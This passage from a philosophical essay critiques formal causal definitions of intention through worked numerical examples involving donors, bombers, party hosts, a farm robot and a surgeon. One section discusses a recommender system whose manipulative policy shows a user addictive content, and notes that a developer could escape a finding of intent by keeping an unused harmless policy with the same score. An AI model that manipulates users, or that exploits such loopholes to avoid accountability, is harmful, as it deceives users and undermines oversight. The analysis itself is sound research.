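Ward and colleagues motivate minimal sets with the example of Alice, who gives to charity because she wants to help people, wants her friends to think well of her, and values the tax deduction. She would not donate if she got only one of these benefits. Donating also signs her up for a newsletter, which she doesn't care about. They introduce the example by saying that "any one reason alone may be insufficient for the agent to act", which suggests that the one-outcome test fails because each reason is too weak.

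Numbers show otherwise. Let each benefit be worth 4 to Alice and the newsletter 0.

| Cost of donating | Surplus | Would one benefit alone be worth the cost? | Minimal sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | yes | all three benefits together |
| 5 | 7 | no | any two benefits |
| 10 | 2 | no | any one benefit |

Ward and colleagues' description of Alice fits both the second row and the third. When donating costs 10, each benefit is far too weak to make her donate on its own, but the one-outcome test works. If we guarantee the tax deduction, the other two benefits are worth only 8, so she keeps the money. When donating costs 5, the other two benefits are worth more than the cost, so she still donates and the test fails. It also fails at a cost of 3, where each benefit would have been reason enough by itself.

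The one-outcome test fails when the remaining reasons are strong enough that the agent would still act. For Alice, this happens whenever the cost is below 8. Minimal sets correctly identify each benefit as intended and the newsletter as unintended in all three rows.

### Reasons that drop out

Minimal sets work less well when the reasons differ in size. Suppose Erin moves to another city. She gains 5 from living near her family, 3 from a larger flat and 1 from better weather, and loses 2 from the move itself, so her surplus is 7. Family and flat together give 8, which reaches the quota of 7, but family and weather give only 6, and flat and weather only 4. The only minimal set is family and flat, so under the test Erin does not intend to get better weather, even though she welcomes it and it added to the case for moving.

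The same thing happens in weighted voting, where voters can have different numbers of votes and a proposal passes if the votes in favour reach a quota. *Power indices and minimal winning coalitions* (Kirsch and Langner, 2008) gives the example of the European Economic Community of 1958–1972. France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 2 each, and Luxembourg 1, with a quota of 12. Every other country had an even number of votes, so no group without Luxembourg could have exactly 11, and Luxembourg's vote could never change the result. Luxembourg therefore belonged to no minimal winning coalition, just as the weather belongs to no minimal set of Erin's reasons.

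One could accept this about Erin, since the weather couldn't have tipped her decision and was perhaps only a bonus. This defence is harder to maintain if we vary the cost of the move.

| Cost of moving | Surplus | Minimal sets | Does Erin intend to get better weather? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | family and flat | no |
| 3 | 6 | family and flat; family and weather | yes |
| 4 | 5 | family | no |
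| 5 | 4 | family; flat and weather | yes |
| 6 | 3 | family; flat | no |

Only the price of the move changes from row to row, while the weather and Erin's feelings about it stay the same. Yet whether the weather counts as intended depends on whether some combination of the other benefits falls just short of the quota. At a cost of 4, even the larger flat no longer counts as intended. Hardly anyone would change their view of why Erin moved on learning that the removal firm had charged 3 rather than 2. If the outcome worth 1 were a harm to somebody else, whether it counted as intended would depend on the price in the same way.

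Grading Erin's reasons by counting may seem a natural repair, but the grades still depend on the cost. The *Banzhaf score* of a voter is the number of winning coalitions that would lose without that voter. We could likewise score each reason by the number of qualifying sets that would not qualify without it. At a cost of 2, the scores for family, flat and weather are 2, 2 and 0. At a cost of 3 they are 3, 1 and 1, and at a cost of 4 they are 4, 0 and 0. The flat therefore scores the same as the family at a cost of 2, but only the same as the weather at a cost of 3 or 4.

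Ashton's other repair, merging outcomes with the same causes, does remove the problem. All three benefits come from the move and Erin welcomes them all, so they merge into one outcome worth 9, which reaches the quota at any moving cost she would accept. But the repair also makes every welcome by-product count as intended. If the removal men leave her a free pen and she is mildly pleased to have it, the definition implies that she moved with the intention of getting a pen.

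### Which alternatives to compare

So far the agent has had one alternative. When there are several, the verdict also depends on which ones are in the reference set, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give an example in which the obvious choice of reference set gives the wrong verdict.

Daniel, a philanthropist, values each school and each clinic he supports at 1. Program 1 supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, and program 2 supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each program has an overhead of 1, so program 1 gives him 8, program 2 gives him 6, and doing nothing gives him 0. He chooses program 1, and we would naturally say that he intends to support both the schools and the clinics.

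| Fixed as under program 1 | Daniel's utility from program 2 | Daniel's utility from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 6 | 0 |
| 5 schools | 9 | 5 |
| 4 clinics | 5 | 4 |
| 5 schools and 4 clinics | 8 | 9 |

An entry of 8 or more means the alternative has become at least as good as program 1. When the reference set contains both alternatives, the schools alone qualify, because Daniel would switch to program 2 if the five schools were safe. The schools and clinics together then fail the minimality clause, so he intends to support only the schools. If doing nothing is the only alternative, neither outcome is enough on its own, and he intends both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore let the modeller choose the reference set and suggest using the default action, which is often to do nothing. They add that the full list of actions may be too long to compute with and that people often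 compare an action with doing nothing.

The default comparison with doing nothing isn't always enough. In another example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, an agent can save Tom and Jim, which ruins his new shoes, or save George, which doesn't. He values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and subtracts 1 for the trouble of any rescue. Saving George gives him 9, saving Tom and Jim gives him 8.5, and doing nothing gives him 0, so he saves George. Compared with doing nothing, he intends only to save George, because his shoes would have been safe at home too. Only a comparison with the other rescue shows that he was also protecting his shoes, since saving Tom and Jim would give him 19 if the shoes were guaranteed to survive. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore suggest adding the action that society regards as moral to the comparison.

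The two pieces of advice can conflict. If Daniel lives in a society that cares more about clinics and regards program 2 as the moral choice, we have to add program 2 to the reference set. Under the definition, Daniel then no longer intends to support the four clinics he is paying for.

In their last example, a man has two job offers. Both jobs pay \$1,000, which adds 5 to his utility, and both take effort that lowers his utility by 1. The first job would also impress his girlfriend, which adds 3, and the second would please his parents, which adds 2. He takes the first job, for a utility of 7. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend, since neither 5 nor 3 reaches 7. Compared with taking the second job, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, because he would earn the money either way.

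Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count this flexibility as an advantage. If everyone expected the man to take the second job, we can treat the money as given. That is reasonable, since "Why did you take this job?" can mean "rather than the other one" or "rather than none". But someone who doesn't know which question to ask, and so includes both alternatives, will conclude that the man intends only to impress his girlfriend, even though he would not have taken the job without the pay.

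*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), which adapts the 2018 definition to models with several decision-makers, also does not specify the set of alternatives. The difficulty doesn't arise in its example of a robot that either patrols or does not, because there is only one alternative.

### One alternative at a time

Ward and colleagues' definition can avoid this problem, depending on how we read it. It requires that some alternative in the reference set satisfy the inequality and that no smaller set of outcomes satisfy it. On the natural reading, both requirements concern the same alternative. Ward and colleagues' proofs support this reading, since in them they pick one alternative and derive contradictions with minimality relative to it. Their restatement of the 2018 definition also names a single alternative, unlike the original.

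On this reading, Daniel's case needs no adjustment. The reference set can include both program 2 and doing nothing. Compared with doing nothing, the schools and clinics form a minimal set, so he intends both, even though the schools would be enough to make him switch to program 2. The man with two job offers intends both to earn his salary and to impress his girlfriend, and the rescuer intends both to save George and to keep his shoes dry.

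For a given reference set, an agent keeps every intention it had under the 2018 version, because if every smaller set fails the inequality for every alternative, it also fails for the alternative with which the larger set satisfied it. But the agent can also gain intentions under this version, some of them absurd.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, Alice gains 10 if her plants grow and loses 1 through the effort of watering them, so watering gives her 9. One of her many alternatives is to smash her own windows, which would lose her 20. If she does that and we guarantee only that the plants grow, she gets −10. If we guarantee only that the windows stay intact, she gets 0. If we guarantee both, she gets 10, which is more than the 9 she gets from watering. The growth and the intact windows therefore form a minimal set relative to smashing the windows, so the definition implies that Alice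 waters her plants with the intention of keeping her windows intact.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version is immune to this. The growth of the plants already qualifies alone when we compare watering with doing nothing, so the strict minimality clause that causes the wrong result in Daniel's case prevents one in Alice's. Both versions still require us to restrict the reference set. We have to exclude good alternatives that would hide a reason in the 2018 version, and terrible ones that would create a reason in the 2024 version. Ward and colleagues mention the "relevant choices" available to the agent, but they don't say which choices are relevant.

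We could admit only alternatives that are at least as good for the agent as doing nothing. That removes the broken windows and leaves Daniel, the job-seeker and the rescuer with the right intentions. But it fails for omissions. Suppose Frank sees a pipe leaking into his neighbour's cellar and says nothing, because he wants the sale of the house to fall through. Every alternative is worse for him than doing nothing, so the reference set is empty. By this definition Frank intends nothing, even though the leak he could have reported is his means of stopping the sale.

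### Ties between policies

Including good alternatives causes the most trouble when one of them is exactly as good as the chosen policy, as in Ward and colleagues' main example. In its original form, nobody falls asleep, and the user is equally likely to want comedy or drama. He always watches, whether the agent uses the helpful policy, which matches his taste, or the manipulative one, which shows addictive content, so each policy has an expected reward of 1.

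Ward and colleagues conclude that the recommender with the manipulative policy intends the user to watch, because any other policy would be just as good if the user were guaranteed to watch. That premise is true, but the helpful policy is just as good without any guarantee. The recommender therefore intends nothing under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition when the reference set includes the helpful policy.

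Ward and colleagues' conclusion stands on the natural reading of the 2024 version. We can compare the manipulative policy with one that always shows the wrong genre and earns 0. To raise that to 1, we have to guarantee that the user watches whether he wants comedy or drama. The recommender therefore intends him to watch in both cases, whatever else is in the reference set.

Under the 2018 version, a small change in score can also reverse the finding that the recommender intends nothing. If the helpful policy misjudged the user's taste 1% of the time, it would earn 0.99, and guaranteeing that he watches would raise its score to 1. The recommender would then intend him to watch. A developer could avoid a finding of intent by always keeping available a harmless policy with exactly the same score, even if the system never uses it.

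Requiring the alternative to become strictly better than the chosen policy would help with some ties but not others. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use this strict inequality when they explain the idea informally, though not in the definition itself. It works for the arsonist whose insurance payment exactly covers his losses. If the payment were guaranteed, he would come out 5 ahead by leaving the garage alone, so he would intend to collect it. But when Louis runs no risk, planting the bomb has no downside for him. Guaranteeing both deaths would make not planting it only equally good, so he would intend neither death. The recommender would also go back to intending nothing, because no policy can earn more than 1.

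Even on the natural reading, the test identifies no reason why the recommender manipulated the user rather than helping him. The manipulative policy has no surplus over the helpful one, so no outcome can count as the recommender's purpose in preferring it. That is probably correct for an agent that cares only about its reward, because its reason for getting the user to watch did not favor either method.

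## Harms that help the agent without being its aim

An agent may regret, welcome or rely on a harm it causes without having acted in order to cause it. The guarantee test separates aims from regretted side effects well, but it is less reliable for harms that are useful to the agent, because a harm can be useful without giving the agent a reason to cause it.

### The bomb on the plane

The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, uses the example of a man who bombs a plane for the insurance. In Ashton's version, the man owns the plane and could go shopping instead. The insurance is worth 100 to him, and the shopping trip 1. The deaths have some negative value to him, which we can set at −20, so planting the bomb is worth 80.

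| Fixed as if he had planted the bomb | Owner's utility if he goes shopping | At least 80? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | no |
| passengers die | −19 | no |
| insurer pays | 101 | yes |
| plane explodes | 81 | yes |
| insurer pays, passengers die | 81 | yes |

The payment alone is a minimal set. So is the explosion, which causes both the payment and the deaths, and so is the presence of the bomb on the plane. No minimal set contains the deaths, so the owner does not directly intend them. Ashton's calculation fixes the bomb, the explosion, the payment and the deaths together, so the set it uses is not minimal, but it gives the same result for the deaths.

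Ashton also notes that the definition needs a utility for situations that cannot occur, such as a payout without an explosion. If the owner values the payout only when an explosion precedes it, guaranteeing the payout alone leaves him with a utility of 1. The bomb and the explosion still qualify as intended, but the payout no longer belongs to any minimal set, so the definition implies that a man who blew up his plane for the insurance money did not intend to collect it. We can avoid this result only by giving the money a utility of 100 however it arrives.

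### Oblique intent

A defender of the test can classify the passengers' deaths as obliquely intended. In English murder trials, a jury may infer intention if it is sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain and that the defendant realised this. Under the Law Commission's draft wording, the defendant need only know that the harm would follow, in the ordinary course of events, if he succeeded in his purpose.

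Ashton turns these two ideas into two conditions, either of which is enough for oblique intent. Let $a$ be the action, $H$ the harm, $O$ an outcome that the agent directly intends, and $C$ a threshold between 0 and 1:

$$\Pr(H\mid a) > C \qquad\text{or}\qquad \Pr(H\mid a,\,O) > C .$$

The condition on the left concerns how likely the harm is given the action, and the condition on the right concerns how likely the harm is if the agent also gets what it wants.

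With a reliable bomb, both probabilities are 1. Ashton then supposes that the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding. The probability that the passengers die is now 0.015, so the left-hand condition fails at any threshold close to certainty. But the insurer pays only if the plane explodes, and everyone dies if it does, so the probability of the deaths given the payment is still 1. The owner therefore obliquely intends the deaths, whatever the threshold. With the numbers above, he would still go ahead, because his expected payoff is 1.5% of 80, or 1.2, slightly more than the shopping trip is worth. Without the right-hand condition, he could escape a finding of intent by using an unreliable bomb.

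This answer works well for deaths that the owner regrets. The two conditions are easier to apply than the guarantee test because they don't mention the agent's utility, but they also cover some odd outcomes. Ashton notes that under them the owner obliquely intends not to go shopping, and finds this slightly strange but unimportant.

In a harder case, which Ashton takes from the legal scholar J. C. Smith, a father throws his child from the window of a burning house, knowing that the fall will badly injure the child and that the fire would kill it. In Smith's view, someone whose purpose is to avoid a result should not count as obliquely intending it. Ashton's formal definition accommodates this view by not allowing an outcome variable to be both directly and obliquely intended.

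That doesn't clear the father. Suppose the child's death is worth −100 to him and its injury −10. If the model has separate variables for survival and injury, he directly intends the survival and obliquely intends the injury, because the injury is certain. If a single variable records whether the child is unhurt, injured or dead, he directly intends the injury, because staying inside would also be worth −10 if "injured" were guaranteed, the same as throwing the child out. Any excuse has to come from outside the theory of intent, such as the defence of necessity, which Ashton mentions.

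Oblique intent covers only harms that are nearly certain, at least if the agent succeeds, whereas direct intent also covers unlikely ones. So a useful harm that is far from certain even if the agent succeeds counts as intended only if the guarantee test counts it as an aim. The American Model Penal Code also distinguishes the two kinds of intent, ranking acting purposely above acting knowingly.

### A welcome extra

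Suppose now that the owner is glad of the deaths because a business rival is on board. The deaths are worth 5 to him and the insurance payout is worth 100, so planting the bomb gives him 105. The outing he gives up is worth $s$.

If the payment were guaranteed, going out would give him $100+s$, which reaches 105 when $s$ is at least 5. If only the deaths were guaranteed, going out would give him $5+s$, which reaches 105 when $s$ is at least 100.

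| Value of the outing | Minimal sets made up of the payment and the deaths | Does he intend the deaths? |
|---|---|---|
| below 5 | payment and deaths together | yes |
| from 5 up to 100 | payment | no |
| from 100 up to 105 | payment; deaths | yes |

The explosion is a minimal set by itself in every row, but this does not change the result for the deaths. Once the outing is worth 105, the agent has no reason to prefer the bomb.

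The quota rule produces this result, just as it made the weather one of Erin's reasons for moving in some cases but not others. The result is harder to dismiss when the effect is a harm. The bomb, the passengers and the owner's attitude to the deaths are the same in every row. Yet he counts as intending to kill the passengers with Ashton's shopping trip, worth 1, but not if his friends invite him to a lunch worth 6. A prosecutor applying this rule would have to establish how much the defendant valued his plans for the afternoon.

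Each row has a rationale. When the outing is worth less than 5, the deaths would have been reason enough to give it up, even if the insurance money had been safe. When it is worth more than 100, the insurance alone would not have persuaded him, and the deaths made the difference. In between, the deaths were neither sufficient nor necessary to change his decision, so it is fair to call them a bonus. People distinguish between being glad of a result and acting to get it, so a defender can accept the middle row on its own. But no such defence explains why a bonus should become an aim again when the outing is worth even more.

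Oblique intent covers the owner in all three rows because the deaths are certain. It no longer covers him if they are not. Suppose the plane might be empty when the bomb goes off, so that an explosion kills people only half the time, and the deaths are worth 10 to him when they occur. They still contribute 5 on average, and under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version the thresholds don't change. If lunch is worth 6, he does not directly intend the deaths. He does not obliquely intend them either, because their probability given the payment is only one half. He therefore has not intended his rival's death in any sense, even though he bombed his plane hoping for it.

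The same instability affects a case that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say their definition gets right. They change the trolley problem so that the man on the side track is about to blow up ten other people. Under their definition, a bystander who pulls the lever intends both to kill this man and to save the five people on the main track.

If each death counts as −1, pulling the lever gives −1 and leaving it alone gives −15. If only the man's death is guaranteed, leaving the lever alone gives −6, because he and the five die. If only the five's survival is guaranteed, it gives −10, because only the ten die. If both are guaranteed, it gives −1, the same as pulling the lever, so the bystander intends both outcomes.

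But this assumes that pulling the lever does him no harm. If he burns his hand on it and values the burn at −6, pulling gives −7. The man's death is now sufficient by itself, since −6 is better than −7, and no minimal set contains the rescue of the five. Under the definition, the bystander still intends to kill the man but no longer intends to save the five, even though his injury ought to make him look better.

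### The broken fence

A harm can also be useful for a task the agent is not doing. For example, a farm robot might be able to either clear scrub along a boundary fence or fetch logs from the next field. Clearing the scrub is worth 5 to the robot and breaks the fence. Fetching the logs would be worth 10 if the fence were broken, but is worth 0 while the fence is intact because the robot can't reach them.

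| | Fence intact | Fence broken |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the scrub | 5 | 5 |
| Fetch the logs | 0 | 10 |

The robot clears the scrub because, as things stand, this gives it 5 and setting off for the logs gives it 0. If the fence were guaranteed to be broken, the robot would do better to fetch the logs. The broken fence is therefore a minimal set by itself, so the robot broke the fence intentionally under both definitions.

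That verdict is wrong, because a broken fence is no use to a robot that is clearing scrub. The robot would have cleared the scrub in the same way if the fence had been unbreakable. The calculation gives this verdict because a broken fence would have been useful for a different plan.

Ward and colleagues' theorems don't rule out this result. The robot's decision causes the fence to break, and there is a path from the decision through the fence to the robot's utility, because the fence's state affects how much fetching logs is worth. The verdict conflicts only with intuitive judgement, though I doubt many people would defend it on reflection.

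We could remove fetching the logs from the reference set and compare clearing the scrub only with doing nothing. The break would then no longer count as intended, because doing nothing is worth 0 whether or not the fence is broken. But the example of the man who saved George to protect his shoes shows that the comparison sometimes needs another active option. Requiring alternatives to be at least as good as doing nothing wouldn't exclude fetching the logs either, because both are worth 0.

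### A condition left out of the definition

A more promising repair is to require that the agent prefer how its chosen action affects the variables in question to how the alternative affects them. Just before their formal definition, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that this preference and the guarantee test together suggest an intention. Their definition includes only the guarantee test, and Ward and colleagues also leave out the preference condition.

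In the notation of the guarantee test, with π the chosen policy, π̂ the alternative and **Y** the set of variables, the missing condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\;>\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,U_{\mathbf{Y}_{\hat\pi}}\,\big].$$

The agent follows its chosen policy on both sides, but on the right the variables in **Y** take the values they would have had under the alternative. The robot fails this condition because clearing the scrub is worth 5 whether the fence is broken or intact. So by this definition the robot did not break the fence intentionally, which is the result we want.

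The result depends on using the chosen action on both sides of the comparison. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula doesn't name an action, so it has to come from the circumstance. If we use the alternative, we compare fetching logs with the fence broken, worth 10, to fetching logs with the fence intact, worth 0. The robot then passes, and we get the wrong verdict again.

With the added condition, the definition still counts a means as intended even if the agent would rather avoid it. Bob still intends his garage to burn, because the insurer would not pay if he set the fire and the garage failed to burn.

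The new condition gives the wrong result for Carol's warning. She sent the same message by email and by text, and the guarantee test correctly implied that she intended each to arrive. If she presses the key and the email fails, the text still gets through, so she gets 9, the same as if both had arrived. She therefore has no preference about the email given the text, or about the text given the email, and she fails the condition for both. If we add a variable for whether her friend is warned, she counts as intending to warn her friend but not as intending either message to arrive. The new condition again depends on what would happen if an outcome did not follow, so it has the same trouble with backups.

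We must also choose whether to apply the condition to each outcome or to the minimal set as a whole. Jones, who poisoned Smith because he would otherwise have had to shoot him, satisfies the condition only if we apply it to the whole set. Smith dies under either option, so the two sides of the condition are equal for the death alone.

If the condition is applied to the whole set, however, the broken fence again counts as intended. Suppose that clearing the scrub yields firewood worth 2 and open ground worth 3, and that fetching the logs through a broken fence is worth only 4. Neither the broken fence nor the firewood is now enough to make the robot switch, but together they give it 6, which is more than the 5 it gets from clearing the scrub. The pair is therefore a minimal set, and it passes the condition because of the firewood.

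We can handle both cases by testing each outcome against the value it would have under the alternative *with the rest of the minimal set held fixed*. The same correction repaired the proof linking intention to actual causation. If Jones neither poisons nor shoots, Smith lives. Poisoning is worth 9 to Jones if Smith dies and −1 if he lives, so Jones intends the death. The fence would be intact under the alternative, with or without the firewood, and the robot is indifferent to whether the fence is broken, so it does not intend the break. The test still excludes Carol's messages.

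A defender can get rid of the fence case, but must then deny that people intend means for which they have a backup. The repair leaves other problems unsolved. The plane owner prefers the deaths in every row of his table, so he always meets the condition and the thresholds remain. Alice prefers intact windows while she waters her plants, so under the 2024 version she still has an absurd intention when watering is compared with smashing the windows.

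### Kamm's party

The fence would have been useful only if the robot had acted differently. An outcome can also be useful only because it removes an objection that the agent's own action creates.

The philosopher Frances Kamm describes a host who wants to throw a party for fun but would not if she had to clean up alone. She foresees that her friends will feel indebted and will therefore help. She throws the party partly because she expects this, yet Kamm denies that she throws it *in order to* make her friends feel indebted. In *The Loop Case and Kamm’s Doctrine of Triple Effect*, Liao (2008) sets out Kamm's argument and disputes much of it.

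Let the fun be worth 5, the cost of giving the party 1, and a mess that nobody cleans up −8. Since the guests clean up, the party is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to the host, and not giving it is worth 0.

| Fixed as if the party had taken place | Host's utility without a party | At least 4? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | no |
| guests feel indebted | 0 | no |
| there is a mess | −8 | no |
| there is a mess, guests feel indebted | 0 | no |
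| host has fun | 5 | yes |

The indebtedness is of no use to the host if there is nothing to clean, so only the fun forms a minimal set. The host therefore does not intend the indebtedness.

The answer changes if we ask whether she would have acted without the indebtedness. The party would then be worth 5 − 1 − 8 = −4, so she would cancel it. Kamm discusses this question as the *Counterfactual Test* and uses the party to argue that it is a poor guide to intention. The guarantee test is also counterfactual, but it gives the same answer as Kamm.

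The fence example shows why the two tests can give different results: they value an outcome under different actions. The guarantee test measures what an outcome would be worth if the agent had done something else, while the Counterfactual Test measures what it is worth given what the agent did. The two amounts are equal when values simply add up, but here they depend on the action. The indebtedness is worth 8 to the host if she gives the party and nothing if she does not. The broken fence is worth nothing to the robot if it clears the scrub and 10 if it fetches the logs.

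Liao adds a variant that shows the guarantee test can distinguish the two motives. Someone running for the board of a country club throws a party so that friends will feel indebted and vote for him. If the votes are worth 6 to him and the other numbers stay the same, the party is worth 10. Without a party, he would get 6 if the indebtedness were guaranteed, since that secures the votes, 5 if the fun were guaranteed, and 11 if both were. He therefore intends his guests to feel indebted, even though they feel the same as the other host's guests.

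### Acting because of an effect

Kamm draws the distinction for a moral purpose. Under the traditional *doctrine of double effect*, it can be permissible to cause a harm that one foresees but wrong to cause the same harm intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a Catholic formulation in which the agent may permit a bad effect but may not positively will it. Kamm's *doctrine of triple effect* adds a category between intended and merely foreseen effects: those that the agent acts because of, but not in order to produce. In her terms, the fun is the host's primary reason for giving the party, the mess would defeat that reason, and the guests' indebtedness defeats that defeater.

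Kamm uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of what intentions do to show that an agent can act because of an effect without intending it. As she reads him, someone who intends a result looks for means to it, would try another way if one failed, and drops plans that conflict with it. The host doesn't look for ways to make her friends feel indebted. She needn't try another way if they feel no debt, or drop plans that would prevent the feeling.

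Liao replies that this standard is too strict. Suppose that at a party, our mortal enemy asks us to pass a tray, not knowing that it contains nuts to which he is deathly allergic. We see our chance to kill him and pass the tray. We clearly intend his death, even though we didn't look for a way to kill him and may not be inclined to try again if he doesn't eat the nuts.

The guarantee test handles this better than Bratman's conditions. If the death is worth 10 to us and politeness is worth 1, the death is our largest reason for passing the tray, and the test always counts the largest reason as intended. A defender can therefore accept Kamm's verdict on the host without relying on the part of her argument that Liao refutes.

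The verdict may not hold if the host's aim is described differently. Perhaps she has a single aim, a fun evening that leaves her house as she found it, and her friends' sense of debt is a means to that. Liao raises a similar objection to Kamm's treatment of a looping trolley track, where he thinks she divides one aim into two.

The objection also has force against the guarantee test. Suppose that fun and mess are inseparable, so a single variable represents a lively, messy evening. The evening is worth −3 if nobody cleans up and 5 if somebody does. Suppose also that the guests feel indebted because the host invited them. If only the evening is guaranteed and she invites nobody, nobody feels indebted, so she gets the fun and an uncleaned mess, worth −3. If only the indebtedness is guaranteed, she gets 0. Guaranteeing both gives her 5, which is more than the 4 she gets from the party. The two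 now form a minimal set, so the test implies that she intends the indebtedness. Kamm's verdict follows from the test only if the host could, at least in the model, have the fun without the mess.

*Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect* (2010) defends a definition without guarantees, on which an agent intends an effect if the effect is the agent's end, or if the agent believes that it belongs to the causal sequence that will result in that end. This handles the fence, which plays no part in getting the scrub cleared, and Carol's two messages, each of which is a step toward warning her friend. It also follows Kamm in separating effects that an agent intends from effects that motivate the action. But it takes the agent's end as given. The verdict on the host depends on whether her end is the fun or the fun without the mess, and the verdict on the plane owner depends on whether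 a welcome death is one of his ends. The guarantee test was supposed to settle those questions from the agent's utilities.

Liao doubts that it matters morally whether the host intends the indebtedness. He imagines that we invite a very rich friend to an expensive restaurant. We want a pleasant evening together and would not arrange it if we had to pay, but we foresee that the friend will insist on paying. We don't invite him in order to make him pay, yet we seem to take advantage of him, and it would be more respectful to ask him openly about paying. Liao thinks the same of the party.

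Kamm answers that the party guests only remove a threat which they themselves present, and do not leave the host better off than she would have been without them. That fits the restaurant less well, since the friend also pays for our dinner. Liao answers that friends don't aim merely to break even with each other. He adds that little changes if we resolve to pay the bill ourselves and refuse the friend's first offers. We then risk having to pay, but we may still regard him as merely a source of money.

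A defender of the guarantee test can accept all of this, because Liao's complaint is about how the host treats her friends, and a person can use others without intending every feeling she relies on. Markoč (2016) goes further in a doctoral dissertation, arguing that intentions never bear directly on whether an act is permissible, although they may show what kind of person the agent is or whether we should blame or praise them. On that view, showing that the host lacked an intention would not make it permissible to throw the party.

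The concession is a bigger problem if intention is supposed to define other wrongs. Ward and colleagues list manipulation among the concepts that depend on intention. If manipulating people required intending the feelings used to influence them, the guarantee test would imply that the candidate who wants votes is manipulating people but the host who counts on her friends' guilt is not.

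## Outcomes that depend on chance

Most of the agents so far have known what their actions would cause. An agent that doesn't know can act to influence a variable and get the opposite of what it wanted. The guarantee test then has to identify both the variable the agent intended to influence and the value it intended.

### The surgeon

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a surgeon whose cancer patient dies. Ward and colleagues make the surgeon a robot and add that the patient has no chance of surviving without the operation. Suppose that the operation succeeds with probability 0.2, and that the surgeon assigns a utility of 10 to the patient's survival and −1 to operating. The expected utility of operating is then 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, and that of not operating is 0.

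If we fix whether the patient lives, not operating is worth 2, so this variable is a minimal set. The surgeon operated to affect whether the patient lives. But the fixed variable takes the value "dies" in 80% of cases, so we can't tell from the calculation alone whether the surgeon intended to save the patient or to kill them.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner settle this with their best-value clause, under which the agent intends only the best value that it thinks the variable *O* could take as a result of the action. The value *o* passes if, for every other possible value *o\**,

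$$\mathbb{E}[U_{O\leftarrow o}]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[U_{O\leftarrow o^*}] .$$

Here the arrow means that we set *O* to that value in every circumstance. For the surgeon, survival gives 10 − 1 = 9 and death gives −1, so the surgeon intends to save the patient.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner see a problem when the best value is very unlikely. They find it strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket "intends" to win \$5,000,000, or that a doctor "intends" to cure a patient who has a 30% chance of complete remission. "Hopes" seems to them a better word in both cases.

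This is a weak objection to a test of purpose. "Intends to win" sounds odd because it suggests a plan that the buyer expects to carry out, but "she bought the ticket to win" sounds natural. Legal definitions don't require the agent to expect success either. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) cites Duff's definition, under which a person intends a result if they want it, believe that the act *might* bring it about, and act because of that belief.

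The requirement that the value be the best one is more of a problem. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that a ticket buyer might be happy with any prize over \$10,000, and that a doctor might be happy with a ten-year remission. Ashton calls the requirement "quite extreme" for this reason.

This definition can even exclude the outcome that justified the action. Suppose the surgeon's 20% chance of success consists of a 5% chance of a full cure, worth 10, and a 15% chance of ten more years, worth 8. Operating is then worth 0.5 + 1.2 − 1 = 0.7. Without the chance of ten more years, it would be worth −0.5, and the surgeon would not operate. Yet under this definition, the surgeon intends only the full cure.

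### Fixing an outcome in some circumstances

Ward and colleagues replace the best-value clause with what they call a *contextual intervention*, which fixes a variable in some circumstances and leaves it alone in the rest. If **w** is the set of circumstances we choose, and *e* is the circumstance that holds, the variable *Y* behaves as follows:

$$Y(e)=\begin{cases}\text{its value under the chosen policy} & \text{if } e\in\mathbf{w}\\ \text{its value by the usual equation} & \text{if } e\notin\mathbf{w}\end{cases}$$

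For each variable we fix, we now choose the set of circumstances in which to fix it. We reject the choice if fewer variables, or fewer circumstances for any of them, would have been enough. The rest of the guarantee test stays the same. The agent intends an outcome in a given circumstance if some choice that passes the test fixes the outcome in that circumstance. For the surgeon with a single kind of success, there are two circumstances, one in which the operation would work and one in which it would not.

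| Where we fix the patient's fate | Surgeon's utility without operating | At least 1? |
|---|---|---|
| nowhere | 0 | no |
| where the operation would fail | 0 | no |
| where the operation would work | 2 | yes |
| in both circumstances | 2 | yes |

Only the third row is minimal. The surgeon therefore intends the patient to live if the operation works, and does not intend the patient to die if it fails. The same would be true if the operation killed a patient who would otherwise have recovered, because guaranteeing that death would only make not operating worse.

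Ward and colleagues also describe a spy who signals enemy submarines to lead them into a minefield that may be to the east or the west. The spy wants a submarine to go east only when the mines are there, so the spy does not aim for any single direction.

Suppose that each location is equally likely, that a signal arrives with probability 0.8, and that a submarine without a signal picks a direction at random. The spy gains 10 units of utility if the submarine hits the mines and loses 1 for sending a signal. Accurate signals succeed with probability 0.9, so their expected utility is 8. Signals that point away from the mines succeed only when the signal is lost and the submarine happens to head towards the mines, which has probability 0.1, so their expected utility is 0.

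If we guarantee the submarine's direction when the signal arrives and the mines are to the east, the misleading signals become worth 4. If we do the same when the mines are to the west, they become worth 8. The spy therefore intends the submarine to go east when the mines are to the east and west when they are to the west. Guaranteeing the direction when the signal is lost adds no value, so the spy doesn't intend the submarine to hit the mines by chance, which is the result Ward and colleagues want.

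However, the result depends on which alternative we compare with sending the signal. If the spy sends nothing, the submarine hits the mines half the time, which is worth 5 on average. To raise this to 8, we need only guarantee that the submarine goes in the signalled direction in cases where the signal arrives and the submarine would have guessed the other way. So when the alternative is silence, the spy does not intend to sink a submarine that followed the signal but would have guessed the same direction without it.

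### A death on the wrong morning

Minimal sets of circumstances exclude lucky results, but they can also exclude results that have nothing to do with luck. Suppose Grace poisons the coffee that Henry drinks every morning. He drinks it at breakfast with probability 0.9 and takes it to work in a flask with probability 0.1. Grace doesn't know which he will do, but he dies either way. Her utility is 1 for his death, −0.2 for the act of poisoning, and 0 for doing nothing, so poisoning the coffee gives her a total utility of 0.8.

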